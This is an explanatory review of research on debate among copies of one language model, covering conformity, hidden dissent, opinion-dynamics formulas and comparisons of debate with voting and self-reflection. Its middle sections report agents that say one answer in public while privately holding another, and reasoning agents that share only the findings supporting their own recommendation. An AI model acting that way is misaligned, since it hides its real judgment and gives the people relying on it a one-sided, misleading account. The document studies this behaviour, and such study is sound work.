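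The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks: HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one wrong option, and MedEInst, a set of medical diagnoses. Agents were least likely to follow the majority on HiddenBench and most likely on MedEInst, where most private clues were neutral and even the decisive one was weak compared with the shared case description. The choice of benchmark affected withholding about as much as the instruction did. This suggests that agents speak up more when they have a strong reason to disagree. If so, following the majority may often be a reasonable response to weak evidence.

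Withholding correlates with smaller gains. To test whether it causes them, Mansuri and colleagues recorded their predictions, then set the withholding rate themselves for four models. To force a rate of one, the software replaced every public answer with the majority's answer, which almost eliminated the gain from discussion. To force a rate of zero, it replaced every public answer with the agent's private one. This increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private, so there was little hidden dissent to reveal.

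This is the best evidence that suppressing dissent harms a team. It also indicates that newer models may gain little from simply being more open, because by the time they agree in public, they also agree in private.

### Why turning off reasoning helped

Mansuri and colleagues also compared runs with reasoning on and off in six of the models (for Gemini, "off" was the lowest level available). All six gained more from discussion when reasoning was off or reduced. The task's design largely fixed how many teams started out right, so the larger gain probably means more correct final answers and not just a lower starting point.

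The proposed explanation is that reasoning makes agents internalize the majority's answer. Turning reasoning off had no consistent effect on how often agents followed the majority in public, but it made them more likely to keep their own answer in private and so return to it later. With reasoning on, internalization was higher or unchanged, and net correction was lower in all six models. In the formula, reasoning raises a and lowers γ, both of which lower c*. Most reasoning models followed the majority less often than the others did, but their threshold was so low that their rate of following stayed above it under every instruction.

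Reasoning agents also tended to share findings that supported their own recommendation and withhold those that pointed to the better candidate. GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence but used it less well. Reasoning teams were more likely to answer correctly when enough evidence had been shared, but this happened less often. Overall, GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion despite being the weaker model.

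The word "internalize" suggests that an agent says something under pressure and then comes to believe it, but the experiment doesn't establish that order. The public and private answers came from two separate calls with the same input, and the private call didn't show the agent what it was about to say in public. A simpler reading is that reasoning agents looked at the majority and the disclosed findings, changed their minds, and gave the new answer both times. The logs support this reading, because in most of the reasoning models' cases that counted as withholding, the findings disclosed so far favoured the majority. These agents may have weighed the visible evidence correctly, but other agents' selective disclosure had left that evidence one-sided.

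The finding may therefore apply only to tasks in which agents hold different evidence. In ordinary peer debate, every copy has the same question and knowledge, so none has private facts to hold back, and reasoning may do more to help agents find each other's mistakes. Reasoning first also reduced conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiments, although these tested single answers rather than whole discussions.

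The threshold is better at predicting which teams will gain more from discussion than at predicting how often teams will recover from a wrong majority. Simulations that used the measured rates underestimated these recoveries, which usually happened after an agent disclosed a decisive clue, because the model doesn't represent such disclosures. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require combining several documents, the net correction rate was always negative, so the model predicted no recoveries, but discussion still produced a small gain. MuSiQue answers are free text, so wrong agents often disagree with one another, and a correct minority can become the largest group without persuading most of the team.

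### Bias, conformity and sampling noise

Physicists have long used simple equations to describe how the atoms in a magnet align with their neighbours, and others have applied them to opinions in human groups. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted them to copies of a language model choosing between two options. Let m be the share of agents that choose one option minus the share that choose the other, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. Leaving out random fluctuations, the balance in the next round is

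m(t+1) = tanh[(λρN × m(t) + h)/T]

Here λ is the strength of conformity, N is the number of agents, ρ is the share of peers that each agent sees (not the reconsideration rate from the previous model), h is the bias of a single agent and T is the sampling temperature. The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is near 0 and levels off at 1 and −1 for large positive and negative x. Without a bias, each round therefore multiplies a small imbalance by about λρN/T. Small leads grow until nearly all agents agree if this factor is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

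The table shows how a 60/40 split develops under this formula with no bias, and under Oh and colleagues' formula.

| Round | Oh and colleagues | Okawa, factor of 2 | Okawa, factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 69.0% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 82.1% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

Physicists call such an abrupt change in collective behaviour at a critical value a phase transition. The change is sharp only in very large groups. In a team of 3 to 10 agents, chance makes the outcome vary from run to run, so the shift from early leads that fade to early leads that grow is gradual.

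Okawa tested the theory on choices with no correct answer, such as picking the letter O or I, or assigning a task to Jane or John, so any lasting agreement was a sign of bias. The experiments raised the probability of one option by different amounts and varied the temperature. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led nearly all the agents to agree within a few rounds. At high temperatures, they remained divided unless the bias was strong.

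More realistic tasks gave similar results. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discussed how to invest $10,000, and at low temperatures they agreed within one or two rounds on portfolios dominated by US stocks. Six copies of GPT-3.5 judged pairs of chatbot responses and converged on preferring GPT-3.5's own responses over GPT-4's. At temperatures below about 0.5, the portfolios earned less and the judgments agreed less with human judgments.

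However, a low temperature increases agreement even when agents don't influence each other. If λ is zero, the formula reduces to m = tanh(h/T), and a bias (h) of 0.2 produces a 60/40 split at a temperature of 1 and a 98/2 split at 0.1. The rapid growth of agreement after the first round is therefore better evidence of conformity than the final level of agreement. Okawa's estimates of λ varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3 conformed most strongly on the Jane-or-John task, while the estimates for GPT-4.1 models were negative, which would mean they moved away from the majority.

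De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured the pull of the majority separately from the agents' own preferences. Groups of 50 copies each chose between two opinions, such as nationalism and globalism. The software repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked which it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion generally followed the curve

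P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where β is the strength of the majority's pull and h is the agents' own leaning. If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, a group can remain for a long time on the opinion that its members would otherwise reject. At β = 2, the limit is a leaning of about 0.27. Agents with that leaning choose their preferred opinion 74% of the time when their peers are evenly divided, so even a fairly strong preference may not free a group from an opposing majority.

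Such lasting majorities were possible for most opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and for about 30% of pairs with GPT-5 mini. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported the opinion the group had rejected. The group switched to that opinion and kept it after those agents left. No agent remembered the earlier exchanges, so the group's current opinions were enough to preserve the new majority.

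Temperature made no significant difference in these experiments, but they covered only 0.1 to 0.5. Okawa observed the largest changes at higher temperatures, so the two sets of observations are compatible. The formulas are harder to reconcile, because in Okawa's, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should reduce the majority's pull to a fifth of its strength. However, if a model is already nearly certain which opinion to support, a moderate increase in temperature may hardly affect its choice.

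### What changes in a larger group

Group size can determine which option copies choose, as well as how firmly they agree. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this in populations of one model in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026). Their agents played a naming game instead of debating. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and gain 100 points if the words match or lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The agents are never told that they belong to a group, as explained by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that took part in the work.

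Running thousands of copies would have been too expensive, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate populations. Populations of 24 agents sometimes amplified the preference of a single agent, sometimes developed a preference that single agents did not have, and sometimes settled on the word that single agents were less likely to choose. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

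Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between the words "White" and "African", the smallest populations shown settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs. This rose to 72.0%, 98.1% and then 100% as the population grew. A word that gets ahead by luck in a small population soon fills most agents' memories and wins, whereas in a large population lucky leads cancel out and any systematic tendency in the model decides the outcome. The population size at which one result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

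If debates behave like the naming game, repeating a debate among three copies could reveal that their agreement was partly luck. A debate among thousands might reach the same answer every time, which would make it look well supported even if it only reflected a bias of the model. But agents in the naming game earn points for matching and have no correct answer to find, so the results are evidence about how agreement forms in groups of different sizes, not about whether larger debates are less accurate.

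### Where the models disagree

All of these models predict that an early lead can grow whether or not the answer is right. They differ on whether the number of peers matters or only their proportions. In Estornell and Liu's framework, every additional message adds influence, and in Okawa's formula, doubling the number of visible peers doubles their influence. In Mansuri's and De Marzo's models, eight peers out of ten have the same influence as four out of five. Experiments with small groups fit the proportional view better, since enlarging a majority beyond a few members often had no further effect on Asch's subjects or on language models. A formula in which influence keeps growing with the number of peers therefore probably overstates the danger of adding copies to a team that already agrees.

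Researchers also disagree about whether a right answer can overcome a majority. It can't in Oh and colleagues' model, but it can in Mansuri and colleagues' model if agents voice their dissent and usually improve their answers when they reconsider. The rates observed in debates fall between these positions and vary with the task. Three copies answering multiple-choice questions overturned only 5 of 48 wrong majorities. In Wu and colleagues' easily checked logic puzzles, agents in a wrong majority moved to the right answer fairly often with the stronger models and rarely with the weakest. In Mansuri and colleagues' terms, the net correction rate is higher for puzzles and for more capable agents.

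Only Mansuri and colleagues separate what agents say from what they would say in private, and their model treats the private answer as either right or wrong. The change from one to the other may be more gradual inside a language model. Ni and Zou found that when Qwen3.5-4B agents kept giving in to scripted peers, the internal signal for the fact behind the original answer weakened from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third, but did not disappear.

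None of the models represents the content of arguments. An agent that finds a proof has the same influence as one that guesses, and any difference between them enters only on average, through rates such as r. The two-option models also don't allow agents to produce an answer that nobody held at the start, although Du and colleagues saw teams do so. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out a related problem with classical models in which people average their opinions with those of others. Averaging keeps a group within the range of its initial opinions, but groups of some language models move outside it.

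The models also mostly leave out reconsideration instability. In Oh and colleagues' formula, two agents that agree never change their answer, and in Mansuri and colleagues' model, agents reconsider only when they see dissent. Yet GPT-4o often changed its answers to contested questions when simply asked again. Such random changes could reopen a settled question by reintroducing another answer, or could break up a correct majority. Mansuri and colleagues saw signs of this instability in their own data, where GPT-4o-mini's private answers changed whether or not any dissent was visible. Their model also assumes that agents reconsider more often in proportion to the dissent they see, but this held in only a minority of their settings.

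The three models imply different ways to prevent entrenchment. In Okawa's model, a higher temperature, fewer visible peers or a mix of language models would weaken the majority's pull, but wouldn't make the right answer more likely to win. In Oh and colleagues' model, the initial share determines everything afterwards, so the agents' answers have to be improved before they talk. In Mansuri and colleagues' model, protecting dissent helps only when agents can recognize a better answer once they see it.

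## Whether debate does better than a vote

A debate that only entrenches the early majority returns the same answer as the initial vote and uses more compute. To beat the vote, debate has to correct more wrong majorities than it overturns right ones, and this gets harder as the vote gets more accurate. If the initial vote is right on 90 questions out of 100 and debate overturns 5% of those right majorities, it loses 4.5 correct answers and has to correct 45% of the 10 wrong majorities to match the vote.

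Instead of running a debate, an operator could use the same amount of computation to draw more answers and take a vote, ask each copy to reconsider without seeing its peers' answers, or let a single copy reason for longer. In Du and colleagues' original experiments, debate beat a vote on arithmetic by almost 13 points, but later comparisons have mostly favoured these less computationally intensive methods.

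### Five copies on seven tests

In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li, the same researchers who removed the names from debates, gave teams of five copies of a small model seven tests. The tests covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, everyday knowledge, choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two texts. In the main version of the debate, every copy saw all the answers from the previous round. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests.

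| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Initial vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With both models, the initial vote was more accurate than debate. It used only five answers per question, while two rounds of debate used fifteen and five rounds used thirty. Longer debates did worse, and after three rounds the Qwen team was less accurate than a single agent.

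Most of the gap between voting and debate comes from the mathematics tests. On the arithmetic test, the Qwen team's initial vote was right on 99 of 100 problems, compared with 76 after two rounds of debate and 67 after five. Debate could therefore improve the result on only one problem, but could worsen it on the other 99. The vote was this accurate even though a single agent was right only 81.4% of the time. With five independent agents at that accuracy, a majority would be right about 95% of the time, and two right answers can also win the vote if the three wrong ones all differ. If both mathematics tests are left out, Qwen's average was slightly higher after two rounds of debate (70.3%) than in the initial vote (69.1%), while Llama's was still lower after debate (64.7% versus 66.1%).

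Debate hurt larger models less, but it also helped them little. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting scored within 1.6 points of each other on four tests. With Qwen2.5-32B, they scored within a point of each other on school mathematics and on the continuation test.

In mathematics, debate still did worse than a vote when the copies had different roles. A Qwen team with a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist, a programmer and a general assistant scored 93.7% by vote on GSM8K, but 80.3% after two rounds of debate and 74.3% after five. In medicine, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4% by vote and 84.2% after two rounds of debate, a difference of five questions out of 272. The roles also seem to have helped the vote in medicine, which had scored 79.4% without them.

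Some of debate's early advantage may have come from software that misread the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted final answers with the method that Du and colleagues had used, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and the vote scored 67.0%. When they told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, both scores rose, and the vote beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7%. A second round may therefore raise the score without improving the reasoning, because it gives agents another chance to write an answer that the software can read.

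### A flat average can hide large changes

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a theorem about idealized agents. The agents choose answers in proportion to weights, as in the researchers' model of identity labels, but here each response an agent reads adds 1 to the weight of the answer it contains, whoever wrote it. An agent's belief is the probability that it gives the right answer. The theorem states that if the agents it reads have the same belief as it does on average, its expected belief after the update equals its belief before, which makes the belief a martingale.

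If all agents start with identical weights and each reads every response, including its own, their weights stay identical, so this condition holds in every round. It also holds for agents that see nobody else's answers. It can fail when agents read different sets of responses, for example in a ring where each sees only its neighbours.

Suppose an agent has a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, so its belief is 2/3. It reads three peers with the same belief. On average two of them give the right answer and one gives the wrong answer, which raises the weights to 4 and 2, and 4/6 is still 2/3. The actual responses vary around that average:

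| Peers giving the right answer | Probability | Agent's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 8/27 | 5/6 |
| Two | 12/27 | 4/6 |
| One | 6/27 | 3/6 |
| None | 1/27 | 2/6 |

The average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by probability, is still 2/3. But the agent's belief changes in more than half of cases, and the new belief influences the next round. In this model, groups that start out identical gradually diverge and settle at different levels of belief.

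Real groups often become unanimous. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, counted how many of seven copies were right after each round on JudgeBench, a test of judging AI responses. The counts were widely spread at first but had clustered at zero and seven by the second round. If two thirds of the copies start out right, and debate then leads two thirds of groups to agree on the right answer and the rest to agree on a wrong one, average accuracy stays at 2/3.

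Debate can also remove the benefit of voting if it leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they debate until they are unanimous and individual accuracy stays at 70%, their shared answer is right only 70% of the time. To match the vote, debate would have to raise each agent's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points.

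The evidence for the theorem is mixed. Among the Qwen agents, average individual accuracy in medicine was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds of debate, but in formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The first-round figures also appear to have been recorded after the agents' first exchange, when the largest change in arithmetic accuracy had already happened. Agents were right on arithmetic 81.4% of the time when working alone and 54.0% of the time in the first round of debate. The theorem does not account for a loss like this, because its idealized agents only count answers. Reading each other's calculations may have confused the real agents.

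### When following the majority helps

If debate loses accuracy because agents abandon a correct majority answer, more conformity should help. Choi and colleagues tested two rules that pull agents towards the majority. Under the "conformist" rule, an agent whose answer matches the majority keeps it without reconsidering. Under the "follower" rule, an agent adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time and otherwise responds as usual.

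Both rules improved on plain debate. After two rounds, the Qwen team averaged 76.3% with either rule, compared with 73.3% in plain debate. After five rounds, it averaged 75.2% with the conformist rule and 75.8% with the follower rule, compared with 70.8% in plain debate. These plain debate scores differ slightly from those in the main comparison. Nearly all of the conformist rule's gain after five rounds came from the two mathematics tests, where plain debate had lowered scores the most.

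This result complicates the case against conformity, because a majority is usually more accurate than its average member when errors are scattered, so an agent that follows it will often improve. But neither rule raised the team's average above the 76.9% that the initial vote scored. The rules mainly kept debate from losing the accuracy the vote had already reached, and they would not help a minority with the right answer.

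Choi and colleagues also tested an "oracle" version of debate, in which the software used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, the team's average accuracy was 82.9%, and its accuracy in formal logic was 68.3% instead of 50.0%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires already knowing the right answers.

The oracle figure also overstates what agents would gain by holding on to right answers. The software stops an agent only once it is right, so wrong agents get more attempts. Random guessing among four options has a 25% chance of being right on the first attempt, but an 82% chance of being right at least once in six attempts.

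### A second look without peers

A vote after the same number of rounds without peers is a better baseline for debate than the first vote. *The Cost of Consensus* reports this comparison for teams of ten copies, which answered alone and then revised twice. In debate, each copy read its nine peers' answers and shortened reasoning. The other two conditions were self-reflection and the control with reasoning from unrelated problems. Every condition ended with a vote.

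GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard covers college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the last round.

| | One agent | Debate | Self-reflection | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
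| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate scored lower than self-reflection in all six comparisons. Its deficit against the better of the two controls was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral but not for Llama.

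The Qwen team's results on GSM-Hard show why these controls matter. In the first round, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on only 39.7% of the problems, so the initial vote cannot have been more accurate than that. Accuracy after debate was 58.8%, at least 19 points higher, but agents that read about unrelated problems gained even more, so the improvement may not have come from talking to peers. Accuracy may have risen because only the first prompt limited agents to four lines.

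The paper describes the agents as conforming heavily, with up to 85.5% adopting the most common answer from the previous round. This figure probably includes agents that already held that answer. When agents read unrelated reasoning, the same measure was about 25% on four-option questions and 1% on numerical ones, roughly what would be expected by chance. The 85.5% is therefore better read as the rate of agreement with the majority than as the share of agents that changed their answers to match it.

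Another measure is how often at least one agent had the right answer but the vote chose a wrong one. After debate, this happened on up to 32.3% of questions (Ministral on GSM-Hard). But on MMLU-Hard, it was more common after self-reflection for all three models, reaching 41.7% for Llama compared with 24.3% after debate. Isolated agents disagree more, so at least one of them is more likely to be right, even if only by luck.

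Ministral's results on GSM-Hard provide stronger evidence that debate turned right answers into wrong ones. Over three runs of 100 problems, the team was right after self-reflection but wrong after debate in 100 cases. In 96 of them, at least one agent had started the debate with the right answer, and in 56 most of the agents had. Conformity to the initial majority can't explain those 56 cases. These agents would have done better under one of Choi and colleagues' majority-following rules.

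Debate used more than twice as many tokens as self-reflection with every model, and up to 3.4 times as many. Almost all of the extra tokens were read rather than written. On GSM-Hard, Qwen teams wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem in both conditions, but they read 15,800 in debate and 3,100 in self-reflection. If reading is cheaper than writing, the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens. For example, if a written token costs four times as much as a read one, debate costs about twice as much as self-reflection instead of 3.4 times.

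A single agent allowed to reason for longer sometimes outperformed the debating team. On MMLU-Hard, one Qwen agent with a larger token budget and instructions to verify its work scored 66.7% using 619 tokens per question, while ten debating agents scored 60.7% using 17,401. On GSM-Hard, however, the single agent scored only 43.5%, well below the debating team.

Self-reflection still outperformed debate with the larger Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, scoring 63.0% to debate's 58.6%. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 removed self-reflection's lead for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, where debate scored 61.7% and self-reflection 60.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

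Format problems could also have exaggerated debate's weakness. With an initial limit of 350 tokens per response on MMLU-Hard, Ministral's debating agents ran out of space before stating an answer in 82% of their final responses, and the team scored 40.7%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 62.0%, only 3.3 points below self-reflection.

In Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o teams, the vote was equally accurate after debate and after self-reflection. This suggests a milder conclusion than the Ministral results do. With a more capable model, exchanging answers may do no harm but still not be worth the computation it takes.

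### A proof in favour of debate

Hu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Choi and colleagues, with a proof that debate is more accurate than the initial vote. They start from the same framework as Estornell and Liu, in which an agent infers a concept behind the question and answers from it. The proof requires five conditions:

- An agent that has inferred the true concept is more likely to answer correctly than one that has inferred any other.
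- The question is more probable under the true concept than under any other.
- No agent rules out any concept in advance.
- Once the concept is fixed, the agents' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one agent's first response fits the true concept better than any other.

Under these conditions, a single sound response can shift the other agents towards the true concept, and their next responses then reinforce it. Estornell and Liu explain entrenchment by the same mechanism, which here favours the truth.

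These conditions are hard for copies of one model to meet. The second rules out the shared misconceptions that Estornell and Liu warned about. The fourth is hard to satisfy after the first exchange, when the agents have read one another's responses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or strong shared biases could violate it.

In their experiments, seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds on six tests, most of which involved judging AI outputs. Debate beat the initial vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and test, lost in six and tied in one. The average gain was only 0.3 points, because a few losses were large. With Llama-3.1-8B on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only proprietary model tested, gained between 0.8 and 4.1 points on each of the six tests. Many of these differences are within the margin of error.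 The debates also used more computation than the vote, and the experiments had no control to show what the copies would have gained by reconsidering alone.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems are compatible because they describe different situations. Debate is neutral when agents with the same beliefs treat all responses alike, and it helps when a right response carries more information than a wrong one. The underlying difference is that Choi and colleagues' idealized agents can't recognize a good argument, whereas Hu and colleagues' conditions effectively assume that agents can.

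### Comparisons at a similar cost

The strongest recent result for debate among copies comes from Yoa and colleagues' system, which avoids most debates. One agent, the leader, first answers alone, and the software checks the probabilities the model gave the tokens in that answer. If they indicate high confidence, the answer stands. Otherwise, the leader revises it after reading a critique from one other agent, and may then consult more agents one at a time. Those agents have different prompts and temperatures.

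On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Yoa and colleagues ran this process five times with Gemini 2.0 Flash and took a vote over the results. It scored 88.0% using about 5,400 tokens per problem, while a plain vote over seven answers scored 86.4% using about 5,200. The token counts are close enough for a fair comparison, but the lead is only eight problems out of 500. The experiment also didn't test having an uncertain leader reconsider without a peer, so some of the gain may come from giving doubtful answers a second look, regardless of who comments on them.

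Plain debate did much worse in the same experiments. With Gemini on MATH-500, three agents that debated for two rounds scored 74.8%, while a single agent scored 80.0%. The debate also used more than twice as many tokens as the vote. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also found that debate could beat voting with the same amount of compute when agents looked for errors in AI-written answers, but the teams in that study paired different models.

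### Tasks on which exchange helps

The best evidence that plain debate helps copies of one model comes from judging tasks. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses better follows an instruction, debate improved on the initial vote by 1.0 to 4.1 points for all four models Hu and colleagues tested. The initial vote was right only 58% to 78% of the time, so debate had many errors to correct. An agent that overlooks a requirement can also recognize it easily once another agent points it out.

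Ji's three-agent panel had less consistent results when it checked claims against a text. Across six sets of claims, its accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single agent's to 8.5 points above it. Two of the gains and one of the losses were reliable. Ji used a different version of the model for the single agent, so the gains can't confidently be credited to debate.

In mathematics, whether debate beats a vote depends on how hard the problems are for the model and how well it can follow another agent's work. On 1,324 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, GPT-4.1 mini scored 84.7% by vote and 86.4% after plain debate, though debate used two and a half times as many tokens. On easier variants of school problems, the same model's score fell from 94.8% by vote to 93.2% after debate. This pattern fits Wu and colleagues' finding that stronger agents recovered from wrong majorities more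 often on logic puzzles.

College physics was the worst subject for debate in *The Cost of Consensus*. Llama scored 20.8 points lower with debate than with self-reflection, Qwen 12.5 lower and Ministral 2.1 lower, although the sample contained only 16 physics questions. Physics answers can be checked in principle, but that helps only if the agents can do the checking, and these small models may have been unable to tell a sound derivation from a flawed one.

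Debate could also be useful for tasks such as summarizing or planning, where voting is impossible because two answers are rarely identical. Choi and colleagues tested this on 30 news articles, scoring each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. After three rounds, the best debating agent scored 0.283 for single words, compared with 0.276 for the best agent working alone, but it scored slightly lower for longer sequences. The sample was small and word overlap is a crude measure of quality, so it remains unclear whether copies can improve one another's longer work.

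## Assigning agents to disagree

Copies that already agree have little to discuss, so many designers of debate systems instruct one or more agents to object. Dissent is assigned when an agent argues a position because its role requires it, and authentic when the dissenter holds the view. Psychologists who study devil's advocates in human groups draw the same distinction. A copy of a language model dissents authentically if it would have given the dissenting answer without being told to oppose.

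An agent assigned to oppose the others may raise an objection that no copy would otherwise have produced, but the assignment also leaves the team with one fewer voter. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If one of them must oppose the others instead, the remaining two are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9% of the time and split 42% of the time. With splits settled by a coin toss, the team is right 70% of the time, so the opponent's arguments have to raise its accuracy by 8.4 percentage points to match a plain vote.

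### What each instruction requires

| Instruction | What the agent must do | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed side | Argue for a given answer throughout | Which arguments to use |
| A standing order to object | Reject whatever a peer answers | Which answer to offer instead, and why |
| An agreement level | Agree with the others a stated percentage of the time | When to agree |
| A hostile tone | Look for weaknesses in every position | Whether to agree in the end |
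| A planted first answer | Start from an answer it did not choose | Whether to keep that answer |

Giving an agent a fixed side or a standing order to disagree determines its conclusion in advance. An agent told to take a hostile tone only has to look for faults, so it can still agree if it finds none, and its agreement is then informative. All five differ from the honesty instruction in which Mansuri and colleagues asked agents to voice disagreement they already had.

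### What a compulsory objection tells the other agents

Suppose an agent's answer to a two-option question has a 70% chance of being right, and an independent peer, also right 70% of the time, disagrees with it. Such a peer disagrees with 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, so its disagreement changes the odds that the agent is right from 7:3 to (7 × 0.3):(3 × 0.7), or 1:1. A peer told to always disagree objects to every answer, right or wrong, so its disagreement leaves the odds at 7:3.

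An agent assigned to disagree can contribute only through the quality of its argument. Suppose the agent it challenges is right 70% of the time, and it finds a convincing objection to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. After a convincing objection, the odds that the challenged answer is right are (7 × 0.3):(3 × 0.6), a 54% chance, so the agent should keep its answer. After an unconvincing one, the odds are (7 × 0.7):(3 × 0.4), an 80% chance. Switching makes sense only if convincing objections are more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as common against wrong answers as against right ones.

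Copies of a language model may not meet that condition, because a model can argue plausibly for many wrong answers. Hao and colleagues found that specific but mistaken arguments misled every model they tested.

When a question has more than two options, an agent assigned to disagree has to choose an alternative, and its choice may point to the strongest rival answer. If the other agents don't know that the agent was assigned this role, they may mistake its required objection for a considered view and give it too much weight.

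### Early experiments with an opponent

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argued that once a model is confident in an answer, it can't produce new ideas by reflecting on its own work, even if the answer is wrong. They called this problem degeneration of thought and wanted to solve it.

GPT-4o often changed its answer when Hao and colleagues asked it again without including its earlier reasoning in the prompt. In the self-reflection that Liang and colleagues studied, the model instead builds on its previous answers and its own feedback, which may make it more likely to repeat a mistake.

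The remedy used three copies of GPT-3.5. One gave an answer, a second had instructions to disagree and give its own answer with reasons, and a third acted as judge. The debate lasted at most three rounds, and the judge could end it after any of them. One question asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four. The opponent pointed out that the trip around the larger circle adds one turn to the tempting answer of three, the ratio of the circumferences.

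On 200 trick questions, the debate was right 37.0% of the time, compared with 26.0% for a single copy, 27.5% for self-reflection and 29.5% for a majority vote over several samples.

Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the prompt demanded disagreement, this time on translations. Debates needed some pressure to disagree, but the strictest instruction, to disagree on every point, produced disagreement 98.8% of the time without giving the best results. Liang and colleagues suspected that agents under constant pressure to disagree try to win the argument instead of finding the right answer.

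Both tasks favoured an agent assigned to disagree, because Liang and colleagues chose problems whose obvious answer is usually wrong. The translation task used Chinese sentences with misleading literal meanings. A single copy got 74% of the trick questions wrong, so an agent that rejected every first answer would usually have been right to do so.

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this design on seven sets of questions, including medical exams, again with GPT-3.5. The prompt for the opponent, called the devil, began "You disagree with my answer." On average, the final answers were less accurate than the first agent's initial answers. Smit and colleagues attributed the drop to the devil, which had to contradict right answers as well as wrong ones.

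They then told agents "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" and varied X. On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best values improved accuracy by about 15% in debates with the devil and about 5% in ordinary peer debate. Setting X to 90 moved debate with the devil from the worst method to the best on the larger collection those questions came from. On 50 trick arithmetic questions, however, more disagreement gave better results.

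A model that sees one question at a time can't track how often it has agreed, so the agreement percentage works only as a hint about how readily to agree. The best setting for medical questions was 90%, which nearly removes the devil's assigned dissent. That setting also worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral 8x7B. An operator would have to tune the level for each model and type of question, using questions with known answers.

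Later evidence also counts against having an agent reject everything. In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), trios of different small models debated how to respond to harmful requests. In one arrangement, one agent rejected every response and another endorsed every response. Compared with plain peer debate, this lowered the share of unsafe responses for one trio, from 28.8% to 24.9%, but raised it for another, from 34.7% to 36.4%. The share was lower for both trios (21.0% and 28.9%) when an agent asked probing questions, although that agent ran on a stronger model than the debaters.

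### A hostile tone

Qian's debates, in which copies of GPT-5.6 Terra rarely changed their options, also tested the effect of tone. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions. Some groups consisted only of Terra copies, some of three GPT-5.6 models, and some of Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two models from other developers.

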